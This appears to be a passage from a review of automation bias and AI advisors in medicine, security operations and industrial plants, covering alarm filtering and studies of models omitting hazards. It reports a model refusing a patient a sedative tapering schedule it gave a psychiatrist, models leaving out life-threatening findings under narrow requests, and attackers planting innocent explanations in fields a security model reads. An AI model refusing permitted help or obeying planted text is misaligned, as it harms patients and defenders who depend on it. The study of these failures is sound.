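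*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most randomised studies in this field have used written cases that present all the facts. In that study, physicians instead spoke with simulated patients and received AI suggestions during the conversation, and there was also a sign of over-reliance. Real consultations add interruptions and time pressure, so a prescribing alarm would have to compete with these, the conversation and the AI suggestions for the physician's attention.

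### Why people stop looking

Psychologists call it complacency when people check an automated system less often than they should. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, drawing on studies from aviation, medicine and the military, attributes complacency and automation bias to how people divide limited attention. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, summarises the review as finding that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they are under heavy mental load.

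People who check a gauge less when they have an aid need not be lazy, because the aid makes each check less likely to find a problem. Suppose 1 in 100 looks at a gauge finds something that needs action. If an aid announces 94% of these events and never raises a false alarm, a look while the aid is silent finds something only about 6 times in 10,000. Each look takes as much effort as before but is about one-sixteenth as likely to find something, so someone with other work to do will look less. A better aid lowers that chance further. This fits earlier research that Lyell and colleagues cite, in which more accurate automation led to more automation bias.

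When an AI advisor usually mentions serious drug interactions, a doctor learns to skip the prescribing alarm that also warns of them. Nothing seems to go wrong until the advisor misses one.

The account also predicts that people should check less as their workload rises, but the evidence is mixed. Consistent with this prediction, the simulator students had a joystick task to attend to. But Lyell and colleagues found that interrupting students or giving them longer medication lists made no difference to automation bias. Longer lists hardly raised the error rate even without alarms, so they may not have made the task much harder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with medical experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, time pressure didn't change how often wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement, though it did appear to make the resulting errors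 larger.

People sometimes look at the contradicting evidence and still follow the aid, so attention can't explain everything. Lyell and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people opened all the information they needed to see that the automation was wrong but followed it anyway, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system's labels changed how physicians interpreted the results they saw. The system wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug to be more effective for them, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was.

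A doctor who reads the warfarin alarm after reading a persuasive plan could similarly conclude that the alarm is one of the irrelevant ones. Making the alarm louder would do little to prevent this. Alberdi (2009) makes the related point that omission errors with alerting systems have several causes, and that calling them all "over-reliance" encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of those causes.

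### What fluent language may add

Well-written advice is probably harder to resist than a short message, but this is still largely an assumption. Okumura argues that fluent explanations make advice more credible, and that non-experts have trouble telling where a language model is weak because its tone is consistent across subjects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

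Advice doesn't have to be fluent to mislead people. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Each suggestion was only a category on a standard scale, and the first ten were all correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the share for very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Since a single number led to losses this large, fluent prose may not be able to make things much worse.

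Explanations affect how much people agree with an AI. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on a test of AI second opinions, cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they read, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. It also cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't solve the problem.

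The closest test of wording comes from radiology, where *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats for a language model's advice. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses followed the top suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw the standard answer or step-by-step reasoning. This is surprising, since a list of alternatives should signal doubt. Perhaps a list makes the advice look thorough. The format of advice can more than double how often people follow it when it is wrong, and designers can't rely on intuition to predict which format is safer.

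Language models may also leave out doubts when people ask for practical help. Okumura gave four recent models statistics too weak to show cause and effect. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, the models avoided causal claims in at least 91.7% of responses. When it asked for practical advice, they did so in no more than 18.3%. The experiment used business scenarios and no human readers, so it shows only that advice can sound more certain than the evidence allows. A doctor who asks for a treatment plan is making the same kind of practical request.

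Long advice also takes time to read, even when it is correct. *AI Consilium* cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. A doctor whose appointments have a fixed length has to take that time from something else, and could easily take it from checking familiar alarms.

To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to vary only how fluently the same advice is written and measure how people respond to a separate alarm. The existing studies changed several things at once or had no alarm.

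### Results that point the other way

Some researchers have looked for automation bias and found little. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. Accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations, and it improved more often than it fell. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong advice led participants to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and correct advice led them to fix a wrong one in 29.

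Such percentages depend heavily on how often the AI was wrong. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions, or 3%. But among the 48 decisions in which the physician was right and the model wrong, the physician gave way in 35%. The 3% describes the overall harm from a fairly accurate model. The 35% is the relevant figure for an alarm, because it shows how well people resist the model when it fails, and an alarm is needed when everything else has failed.

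The best reason to think an advisor could improve people's response to an alarm comes from research on driving. In some automated cars, the driver can stop steering but must take over when the car signals, which is much like responding to an alarm. A driver with nothing to do gets drowsy and may respond badly. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier simulator study by Mahajan and colleagues, in which a recorded voice gave hazard alerts, reminders and small talk every three minutes. Drivers who heard it were less sleepy, and a follow-up found them 39% more likely to take over successfully.

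That voice was scripted, but Cockram's team tested Zoe, an assistant that used a real language model. Forty people spent 50 minutes in a self-driving prototype on a test track, and 25 of them talked with Zoe for two minutes near the end. Zoe asked what they could see around them and reminded them to keep their attention on the road. The team concluded from video, sleepiness ratings and interviews that the conversation helped people stay alert, but didn't measure responses to an alarm.

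Conversation didn't seem to distract drivers in *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) either. The researchers had expected that talking to a ChatGPT-based assistant might make driving worse, but people drove more steadily with it than in the other two conditions. The assistant spoke only after the driver addressed it by name, so drivers could save their questions for quiet stretches of road. But *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion* (2026) cites an experiment in which a voice assistant's conversational style affected how distracted drivers were, and concludes that natural conversation isn't necessarily safe.

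These results fit the attention account if an advisor's effect depends on how busy the person already is. Cockram and colleagues cite a theory that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands too little of them. A conversation can keep a bored driver alert enough to respond, and it might do the same for an operator on a quiet night shift. A doctor in a busy clinic has no attention to spare, so another paragraph to read is more likely to compete with the warfarin alarm. Zoe also directed people's attention to the road, whereas a treatment plan keeps the doctor's attention on its own text. An advisor that told the doctor to read the alarm might have a very different effect from one that just continued with the plan.

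## Whether AI advisors mention hazards they were not asked about

Paying less attention to alarms does little harm if the advisor warns doctors of the same dangers. But the doctor in the running example asked only for a plan to treat a urinary infection, not whether the antibiotic interacts with warfarin. If the plan leaves out the interaction, the patient can bleed even though everything in the plan is correct.

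*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) is the most direct test of this kind of omission. It builds on a well-known psychology experiment in which about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. In a later version, radiologists searched chest scans for nodules (small spots in the lung), and 83% did not report a matchbox-sized gorilla that researchers had added to the image. Shin asked whether a narrow request has a similar effect on a language model.

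### One scan, three instructions

The main experiment used 64 short written descriptions of chest scans, each pairing one of 8 lung nodules with one of 8 dangerous findings. One of these findings was a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air collapses a lung and can stop the heart. Each model answered every description under three instructions. The open instruction was to report all clinically significant findings, the focused one was to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the exclusive one was to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. Two language models judged whether each answer mentioned the dangerous finding, and a mention counted only if both agreed.

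| Model | Open | Focused | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

A model might omit a pneumothorax because it can't recognise one, so Shin compared each model with itself on the same description. Let R be 1 if the model reports the danger and 0 if it doesn't. The gap for one description is

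R(open) − R(narrow),

averaged over only those descriptions where R(open) is 1. If a model misses the danger even under the open instruction, that description drops out, because it can't show that the narrower request caused the omission. What remains is task-induced omission: the model leaves out something that it reports when the request is broader.

In a rerun of the focused condition, GPT-4o still completed the requested nodule work-up in 88% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 91%. In 69% to 75% of cases, the answer gave a complete work-up but did not mention the danger. A doctor judging these answers by the quality of the work-up would have found little wrong with them.

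The judges originally read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so they could have missed a warning near the end. In the rerun, they read whole answers, and the two OpenAI models mentioned the life-threatening finding in 19% to 20% of cases, about twice the original rate. The rerun took place three weeks later, so changes to the models may explain part of the difference.

Short answers seem to be the riskiest. In a test with 24 descriptions, Shin varied the number of specific questions about the nodule. With no such question, the models reported the danger every time. With one question, the rate fell to almost zero and the average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189. With three questions, answers averaged 1,046 characters and Claude Haiku's rate rose back to 88%, but the OpenAI models stayed at zero. Busy doctors are likely to ask short questions and want short answers,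 and the models did worst under those conditions.

### Driving scenes and newer models

The effect was weaker in 36 written driving scenes, each with a car ahead and a separate hazard, such as a child entering the road. When asked to report the status of the car ahead, the four models mentioned the hazard in 58% to 97% of scenes. Under the exclusive instruction, they mentioned it in 8% to 33%. Shin attributes the weaker effect to how conspicuous the hazards were. An interaction between two common drugs is probably closer to the less conspicuous radiology findings than to a child in the road.

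Three larger flagship models answered 24 of the radiology descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the danger in 0% to 9% of cases under the two narrow instructions. GPT-5, which reasons before answering, never reported it. But GPT-5 often used up its output limit on reasoning and returned nothing, so its result under the focused instruction is based on only 9 descriptions.

Claude Opus 4.8 reported the danger in 83% to 96% of cases. In one answer it introduced the pneumothorax as a finding it couldn't "ethically ignore". Even when told that mentioning any other finding or safety caveat would count as failure, it reported the danger 96% of the time, so a narrow request does not make omission unavoidable. Shin suspects that companies differ in how their training weighs following instructions against reporting danger, but only the companies can check this.

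The leading models of late 2026 are newer than all the models tested, and nobody appears to have published a replication on them. They may resemble Opus 4.8, or training to follow instructions closely may have made some of them worse at mentioning hazards they were not asked about. Other researchers also need to confirm the original results. The descriptions came from a small set of templates, and language models did all the judging apart from the author's spot checks.

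The closest newer evidence is *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, conversations between emergency nurses and patients and asked how urgent each case was. The models' answers depended mostly on the first four turns, in which the patient states the main complaint. Deleting later turns barely changed their accuracy, although GPT-5.5 and Claude could list the warning signs in those turns when a prompt asked for them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the correct urgency, three clinicians scored about 0.9 and the best model scored 0.295. This failure differs from task-induced omission because the later facts bore directly on the question the models were asked. It shows that a model that can identify a warning sign may still give an answer that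 doesn't take it into account.

### Was the model only following instructions?

One objection is that the models did what the prompt told them. This is largely right for the exclusive instruction, which a model obeys by mentioning nothing else. Shin replies that the gorilla experiment works the same way, because people miss the gorilla after the experimenter tells them to count passes. The wording of a question can also affect what doctors notice. In one study Shin cites, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma.

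This reply supports the comparison with people, but it doesn't show that the models did anything wrong. The focused instruction is better evidence that they did. The models were told to write a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the instruction didn't forbid mentioning other findings. A radiologist who noticed a tension pneumothorax while writing such a work-up would be expected to call someone immediately. But the experiment had no human readers, so it is unknown how many radiologists would have mentioned the second finding in the same text.

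AI advisors also leave out hazards outside medicine without being told to. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of privacy and security advice, included a question about removing spyware in a case of domestic abuse. Most models gave the technical steps without warning that sudden removal could provoke the abuser to violence.

A model may fail to warn a doctor about a hazard because it did not detect the hazard or because it answered only the question asked. The doctor is uninformed either way, but the remedy depends on the reason. If the model is following a narrow request, a standing instruction to report any serious danger might fix much of the problem, although the doctor's prompt could weaken its effect. The experiment did not test such an instruction.

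### Omissions in medical advice more broadly

Models also leave out important things when the request is broad. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) used 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for benefit and harm. The researchers then scored the advice of 20 language models and 4 clinical tools that search medical references before answering.

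Following an AI system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

These figures support the concern about silence only indirectly, because an omission in NOHARM means leaving out an action that the specialists considered appropriate, which is not the same as failing to mention a danger outside the question. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, and the automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the advice only implied it. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt asking for complete advice improved the general-purpose models but made the clinical tools worse, so a hospital can't assume that such a prompt will help the product it has bought.

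Doctors may not act on a hazard even when the AI mentions it. In a randomised study within the same project, 101 physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but they often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had given them.

Who asks the question also affects what a model leaves out. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) presented the same clinical problems as questions from patients and from doctors. In one, a patient had ten days left of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose but gave one to a psychiatrist. All five models that could be compared withheld more from patients.

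Safety tests can easily miss omissions, which is a more worrying problem for hospitals. A structured evaluation run by a language model found harmful omissions in 551 responses, but the study's main AI judge gave 477 of them (87%) a score of zero for harm by omission. Two physicians using the same scoring rules agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other, or better, and Gringras attributes the missed omissions to the rules. An advisor that leaves out hazards could therefore pass a safety test largely because of how the test scores omissions.

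### Asking about interactions directly

If the doctor does ask about drug interactions, the advisor is more likely to mention too many. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) took the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients in Bursa, Turkey, in September 2025 and asked ChatGPT-5 to report only major or contraindicated interactions. They compared its answers with those of the rule-based checker in UpToDate, a widely used medical reference.

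| UpToDate's rating | Interactions ChatGPT-5 reported as major or contraindicated |
|---|---|
| No known interaction | 349 |
| No action needed | 35 |
| Monitor the patient | 262 |
| Consider changing treatment | 59 |
| Avoid the combination | 21 |
| Total | 726 |

UpToDate put 80 of the 726 interactions (11%) in its two most serious categories. This is close to the 9% of prescribing alarms that were real in the worked example, so an advisor like this would add mostly unhelpful warnings to the existing alarms. ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 interactions for which UpToDate recommended considering a change of treatment.

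UpToDate can be wrong too, and the model had no information about doses or kidney function. The study's reported sensitivity of 69.8% measures whether the two systems gave a patient's interactions the same grade, not how many interactions the model found. Some of the patient figures also conflict. Ceylan and colleagues report that the typical patient had no interactions according to UpToDate, but also that 84 of the 101 patients had at least one serious interaction. The counts of individual interactions are more informative, though they come from the same data.

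Other direct tests also found high sensitivity and weaker precision. Ceylan and colleagues cite a study of 500 dental cases by Tayeb and colleagues, in which ChatGPT-5 detected 98.0% of serious interactions but had a specificity of only 56.7%. In the NHS medication reviews described earlier, Normand and colleagues found that the system flagged a problem in all 206 patients who had one, but identified every issue correctly in only 121 of them.

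### What silence tells the doctor

An AI advisor's failure to mention an alarm is reassuring only if the advisor checked for drug interactions. A doctor who is used to the advisor's interaction checks, which flag nearly everything, could easily assume that it ran one.

We can use the rates above to estimate how misleading this could be in the earlier example, where 95 of the 1,085 alarms were real. Suppose an interaction check performs as it did in the dental study, and a treatment plan mentions real interactions as often as the models in Shin's focused condition mentioned the second finding, but never mentions harmless ones.

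| Request to the advisor | Share of real interactions mentioned | Chance that an alarm is real if the advisor doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction check | 98% | 0.3%, or about 1 in 300 |
| Treatment plan, highest rate | 53% | 4.3%, or about 1 in 23 |
| Treatment plan, lowest rate | 8% | 8.1%, or about 1 in 12 |

At the lowest rate of unprompted warnings, an AI advisor's silence barely changes the original 9% chance that the alarm is real. A doctor who found this silence as reassuring as silence after an interaction check would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 24.

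These rates come from dentistry and radiology, and nobody has measured the equivalent for prescribing. A model might mention a warfarin interaction more often than a pneumothorax, because the interaction involves the planned drug. It might also mention it less often, because the scan descriptions stated the dangerous finding outright, whereas the model has to connect the new antibiotic with an entry in the medication list to find the interaction. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) records one such failure. A model managing treatment with carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug that can make hormonal contraception fail, asked about contraception but didn't follow up.

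The advisor may not have the relevant information. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues tested Epic's built-in summary tool in 2024 (*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 2026). The tool read discharge summaries and notes from emergency and clinic doctors, so its sources would not have included an alarm that had just appeared on the prescribing screen. Ten physicians commented on 147 of its summaries, noting missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information 5 times. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the tool had summarised. The tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only a small amount of text, which accounts for some of the gaps.

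Most omissions from summaries probably do little harm. TechTarget reported that physicians reviewing 100 summaries from a hospital tool found omissions in 25%, but rated about 88% of the summaries as having no potential for harm. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study in a Dutch hospital, found that blinded clinicians rated AI summaries slightly less complete than physicians' own (a median of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 5) and about equally correct.

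Harmful omissions are hard to spot. A doctor can check a doubtful statement in a summary against the patient's record. But *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) points out that to find an omission, someone has to go through the record, decide which facts matter and then see whether the summary covers them. Doctors use summaries to avoid this work.

### A second model that looks for omissions

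Software could do some of that checking. Shin took 24 nodule reports in which GPT-4o mini had left out the dangerous finding and gave each one to Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with the original scan description and an open-ended instruction to flag any critical finding the report had omitted. Claude flagged the missing finding in all 24 cases. It had omitted about half of the dangerous findings when it wrote focused reports itself, which suggests that its success as a checker came largely from the broader instruction.

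The critic also reviewed reports on 24 similar scans with no second danger, and raised false alerts on three. It criticized the advice about the nodule in one report and missing details in the other two, but did not report a nonexistent emergency in any of them.

A false-alert rate of 3 in 24 would still be a problem in routine use. If 1 plan in 100 left out a serious danger, a critic that caught every omission would raise 100 correct alerts and about 1,240 false ones per 10,000 plans. Only about 7% of its alerts would be correct, a slightly lower share than for the prescribing alarm that doctors already ignore. The perfect detection rate is also uncertain. With only 24 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 14%, and those cases contained six different dangers.

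The critic should preferably be a different model from the advisor, because a model's approval of its own plan is weak evidence that the plan is complete. Wu and colleagues found that models improved medical advice by 2.6 percentage points more on the study's main score when they reviewed another model's work than when they reviewed their own, although using a strong final reviewer mattered more. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) compared ten models and found that those whose later judgements agreed more with their own earlier answers also reproduced more physician-confirmed clinical mistakes.

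Lin and colleagues built another kind of checker, which learned what clinicians include in their summaries from 5,000 hospital admissions. It ranks the sentences in a new patient's notes by importance and flags those that the AI's summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 AI summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed that 5.6 of the ten were meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 for a system that used a language model to judge importance. The checker takes less than 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents per summary.

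Doctors who routinely override drug interaction alarms probably seldom write about them, so a checker trained on their summaries could learn to ignore interactions. The warfarin case doesn't need a trained checker, because the prescribing software has already identified the danger. A simple program could check whether the plan mentions the active alarm, or the screen could show the alarm's exact wording beside the plan. An open-ended critic would be more useful for dangers that no existing rule covers.

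## Whether AI should filter or rank alarms

A second model that looks for omissions adds warnings, but many hospitals and security teams already get more than they can read and would like AI to remove some. An AI advisor could have four powers over the warfarin alarm, and each can hide something different.

If an AI advisor only explains an alarm, mild wording can hide how serious the danger is, but the doctor can still read the original. If it reorders alarms, they all stay on the list, but the doctor won't read those at the bottom if time runs out. If it delays an alarm, perhaps to gather more information, the patient may have left with the prescription by the time the alarm appears. How much delay is safe depends on the hazard. A 90-second delay matters little to a nurse who has an hour to phone a patient, but the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS gives pilots only about 35 seconds.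 If the advisor suppresses an alarm, the doctor never learns of it, and the hospital has no record of how the doctor would have responded.

### What a filter has to achieve

Suppose a hospital's software raises 1,000 alarms, of which 50 are real. A filter that removes 60% of the false alarms and 2% of the real ones would remove 570 false alarms and 1 real one, leaving 429 alarms, of which 49 are real. The share of alarms that are real, called the positive predictive value, would rise from 5% to about 11%.

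If doctors used to act on half of the real alarms, they caught 25. To catch 25 of the remaining 49, they need to act on 51% of them. In general, if people acted on a share a of real alarms before, and the filter loses a share m of them, people break even when they act on a share

a / (1 − m)

of the real alarms that remain. The number of false alarms removed isn't in the formula. It matters because people may respond better to a shorter list, although the override studies give no guarantee of that. But even if doctors still act on exactly half, the filter costs only half a caught alarm per 1,000 and spares them 570 interruptions. Most hospitals would accept that if every alarm were equally serious.

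The lost alarm might have warned of something much worse than the others. If the harm behind each of the other 49 is 1 unit and the harm behind the lost one is H, doctors who acted on half of the real alarms before the filter prevented (49 + H)/2 units on average. With the filter, they can prevent at most 49. If H is 20, they need to act on about 70% of the remaining real alarms to prevent as much harm as before. If H is more than 49, they can't make up for the loss even by acting on all of them. Whether a filter that loses 2% of real alarms is worth using therefore depends on how serious the lost alarms are.

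### Ranking the same alarms

People who can't read every alarm already filter them, usually because they run out of time. Fuchs (2026) reports in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that many organisations never investigate nearly half of their security alerts. If hospital staff could read only 500 of the 1,000 alarms above and took them in order of arrival, they would see about 25 of the 50 real ones.

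With the filter, staff would have time to read all 429 remaining alarms and would see 49 real ones. If the same model ranked the alarms instead, those 429 would come first, and staff could also read 71 that the filter would have deleted. They would see at least as many real alarms, and the other 500 would still be on the list if someone had reason to go back. Suppression therefore has little advantage over ranking when alarms wait in a queue. Prescribing alarms don't wait, because the software has to decide whether to show each one while the doctor is placing the order.

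### Three medical studies

In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) evaluated Sentinel, an AI agent that reviews the blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings that chronically ill patients take at home. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added a language model to COMPOSER, a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) used a year of alarms from a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, to estimate how many a filter could remove, but they did not test a filter.

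| | Home monitoring | Sepsis | Drug allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | Majority vote of three clinicians | Sepsis-3, the international definition | None; earlier doses of the drug taken as a sign of tolerance |
| Sensitivity without the AI filter | 98.1% (fixed thresholds) | 70.8% | Not measured |
| Sensitivity with it | 88.5% | 70.8% | Not measured |
| False alarms | 52 instead of 148 | 0.0086 per patient-hour instead of 0.034 | 52% to 70% of all alarms possibly removable |
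| Missed cases | 12 of 104 instead of 2 | About 41 of 139 either way | Unknown |
| Setting | Offline, on past readings | Live data, but staff did not see the alarms | Offline, on past alarms |

None of the three tested whether clinicians respond better when they get fewer alarms, which is the main reason for having a filter.

**Home monitoring.** Sentinel produced about a third as many false alarms as fixed thresholds, but it missed ten more of the readings that needed action within a day. By the formula above, clinicians who used to act on half of the real alarms would have to act on 55% of Sentinel's to catch as many. Sentinel's labels look more useful for ranking alarms than for filtering them. The thresholds labeled 250 readings "urgent", including all 24 emergencies, while Sentinel put 23 of the emergencies in a group of 56. A clinic could keep the thresholds' alarms and use Sentinel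 only to decide which to read first. Sentinel took a median of 94.5 seconds per reading, which is fast enough because even an emergency allows an hour to contact the patient.

The reference standard is weak. All three reviewers agreed on only 42.8% of readings, and the six clinicians who took turns reviewing were co-authors from AnsibleHealth, the company that runs Sentinel. Two physicians later re-examined the 17 cases where Sentinel's rating most exceeded the majority's and, after discussion, did not side with the majority in any of them. But they could read Sentinel's reasoning while judging, which may have influenced them. Kim and colleagues report no similar review of the 12 readings that Sentinel let pass.

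**Sepsis.** COMPOSER scores each emergency patient's sepsis risk every hour. In the new version, a score above 0.75 always raises the alarm. For scores from 0.5 to 0.75, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs and symptoms, which a calculator uses to rank sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it. The alarm is then raised only if sepsis ranks in the top five and the language model finds a suspected bacterial infection. On older records, this lowered false alarms from 0.037 to 0.0087 per patient-hour, while sensitivity fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 72.1%. The results in the table come from a six-week run in two San Diego emergency departments in 2024.

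This is the best result of the three, but it probably makes the filter look better than it is. Shashikumar and colleagues counted an alarm as correct if sepsis appeared anywhere in the top five for a patient who had it, but as false only if sepsis ranked first for a patient who didn't. A nurse would get an alarm in either case. They also included only patients whose score had exceeded 0.5 at some point, so patients with sepsis who never scored that high don't count as missed.

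The unchanged sensitivity could also hide the loss of some patients' only warning. The old system raised its alarm at a score of 0.6. The new one can flag patients between 0.5 and 0.6, whom the old one did not flag, and silence alarms for others between 0.6 and 0.75, whom it would have flagged. If these groups are the same size, sensitivity stays the same. The language model also has to wait until someone has started writing notes, which could delay an alarm for a disease in which early treatment matters.

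Some of the false alarms may have been useful anyway. Two physicians reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alarm went off.

Prescribers at the Birmingham hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alarms in 2023. Fewer than one alarm in ten concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52%, they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that software could safely suppress 52% to 70% of the alarms.

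The lower figure is easier to defend. The higher one includes the 18% of alarms in which the patient had apparently received the drug only before the allergy was recorded, so that dose may have caused the reaction. Even a later dose doesn't prove that the patient tolerated the drug. The researchers didn't have experts review each alarm, so the study can't show how many real alarms such a filter would remove.

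A language model could look for better evidence of tolerance in the clinical notes. In *HELIOT*, De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis tested such a system on 1,000 synthetic cases whose labels two health professionals had checked. It raised 429 interruptive alarms, where a conventional system would have raised 959, and it recognised all 133 life-threatening reactions. But scripts generated the notes from templates, which makes the reactions easier to find than in real ones. The team also tested the system on 162 real patients, but all their prescriptions had been safe, so that test couldn't reveal a missed reaction.

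### Security operations centres

Security teams have gone further than hospitals in letting AI close alarms. In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), 79% of security operations centres reported using AI or machine-learning tools, though only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Some vendors openly aim to suppress alarms. SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026) reports that Mike Nichols of Elastic, which sells security software, wants only validated, real threats to reach analysts.

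Current tools may be a long way from doing this safely. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested five common designs of language-model agent on 1,247 alerts from a recorded network, of which 225 (18%) were related to an attack. The agents could search the surrounding logs before dismissing an alert or passing it to an analyst. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The designs escalated only 8.5% to 14% of all alerts, so none could have caught every attack alert even if all its escalations had been right.

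The agents tended to treat missing evidence as a sign of safety. When their searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts, although an empty search may only mean the agent searched in the wrong place. They also ran about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, even though nobody may look at a dismissed alert again. Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132.

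Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without sharing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides, using a higher standard of evidence for dismissing an alert. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

That is a large improvement, but the sample was unusually easy because two rules about web-server errors had raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. This shortcut wouldn't work elsewhere, because harmless errors would trigger such rules too. The sample also included only two alerts about an attacker gaining administrator powers, too few to show much about how the system handles rare, severe alarms.

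*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found a similar weakness when a language model filtered alarms in a simulated company network. The model removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. To catch as many attacks as before, analysts who used to act on half of the real alarms would have to act on 72% to 89% of those that remained. Attackers could make this worse by writing innocent explanations into fields that the model reads, a problem that hospitals mostly don't have.

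The results improved when a fixed policy limited what the model could close. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts, so 80% of the detected attacks reached them whatever the model concluded. The model erased none of the 25 attacks left to its judgement in three simulations, but it erased four in three new ones. COMPOSER's 0.75 threshold works the same way. In both systems the AI decides only uncertain cases, so its mistakes can't suppress the alarms that simpler software flags with the most confidence.

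### Industrial plants

In the 2026 plant studies, models read the alarms and propose actions but cannot suppress an alarm. If a model corrects the fault behind a high-pressure alarm, the alarm clears because the pressure has fallen, whereas a filter removes the alarm while the pressure is still rising.

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* reports on 39 episodes in a simulated chemical plant. Under basic automatic control, the plant tripped in 15 of them. With a reasoning model that could choose only from a list of permitted actions, each checked by software, the plant stayed within its limits in all 39. A fixed table of rules did equally well when it had the same information and checks, but the model was better at diagnosis. It identified the cause in all 15 dangerous episodes, compared with 2 for the rule table. An operator could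 use that diagnosis even if the model had no authority to act.

In *OperAItor*, simulated faults stopped the plant in 18 of 20 scenarios when no agents intervened. With checks on their actions, agents built on three of the four language models cut this to between 5 and 8. With agents built on the smallest model, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios without checks, 7 with fixed checks and 15 when a language model did the checking. As in the security studies, fixed limits worked better than having a language model judge language model output.

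Neither simulation shows how human operators would respond. In both, the agents can't bypass the plant's automatic trips, so the likely result of a misjudged alarm is an expensive shutdown. If a filter wrongly removed the warfarin alarm, there would be no automatic trip to limit the harm.

### Learning from past overrides

The easiest way to build a filter is to train it on how people responded to earlier alarms, because hospitals already have the records. In Birmingham, a model that always predicted an override would have been right 98.9% of the time, but a filter based on it would suppress every allergy alarm.

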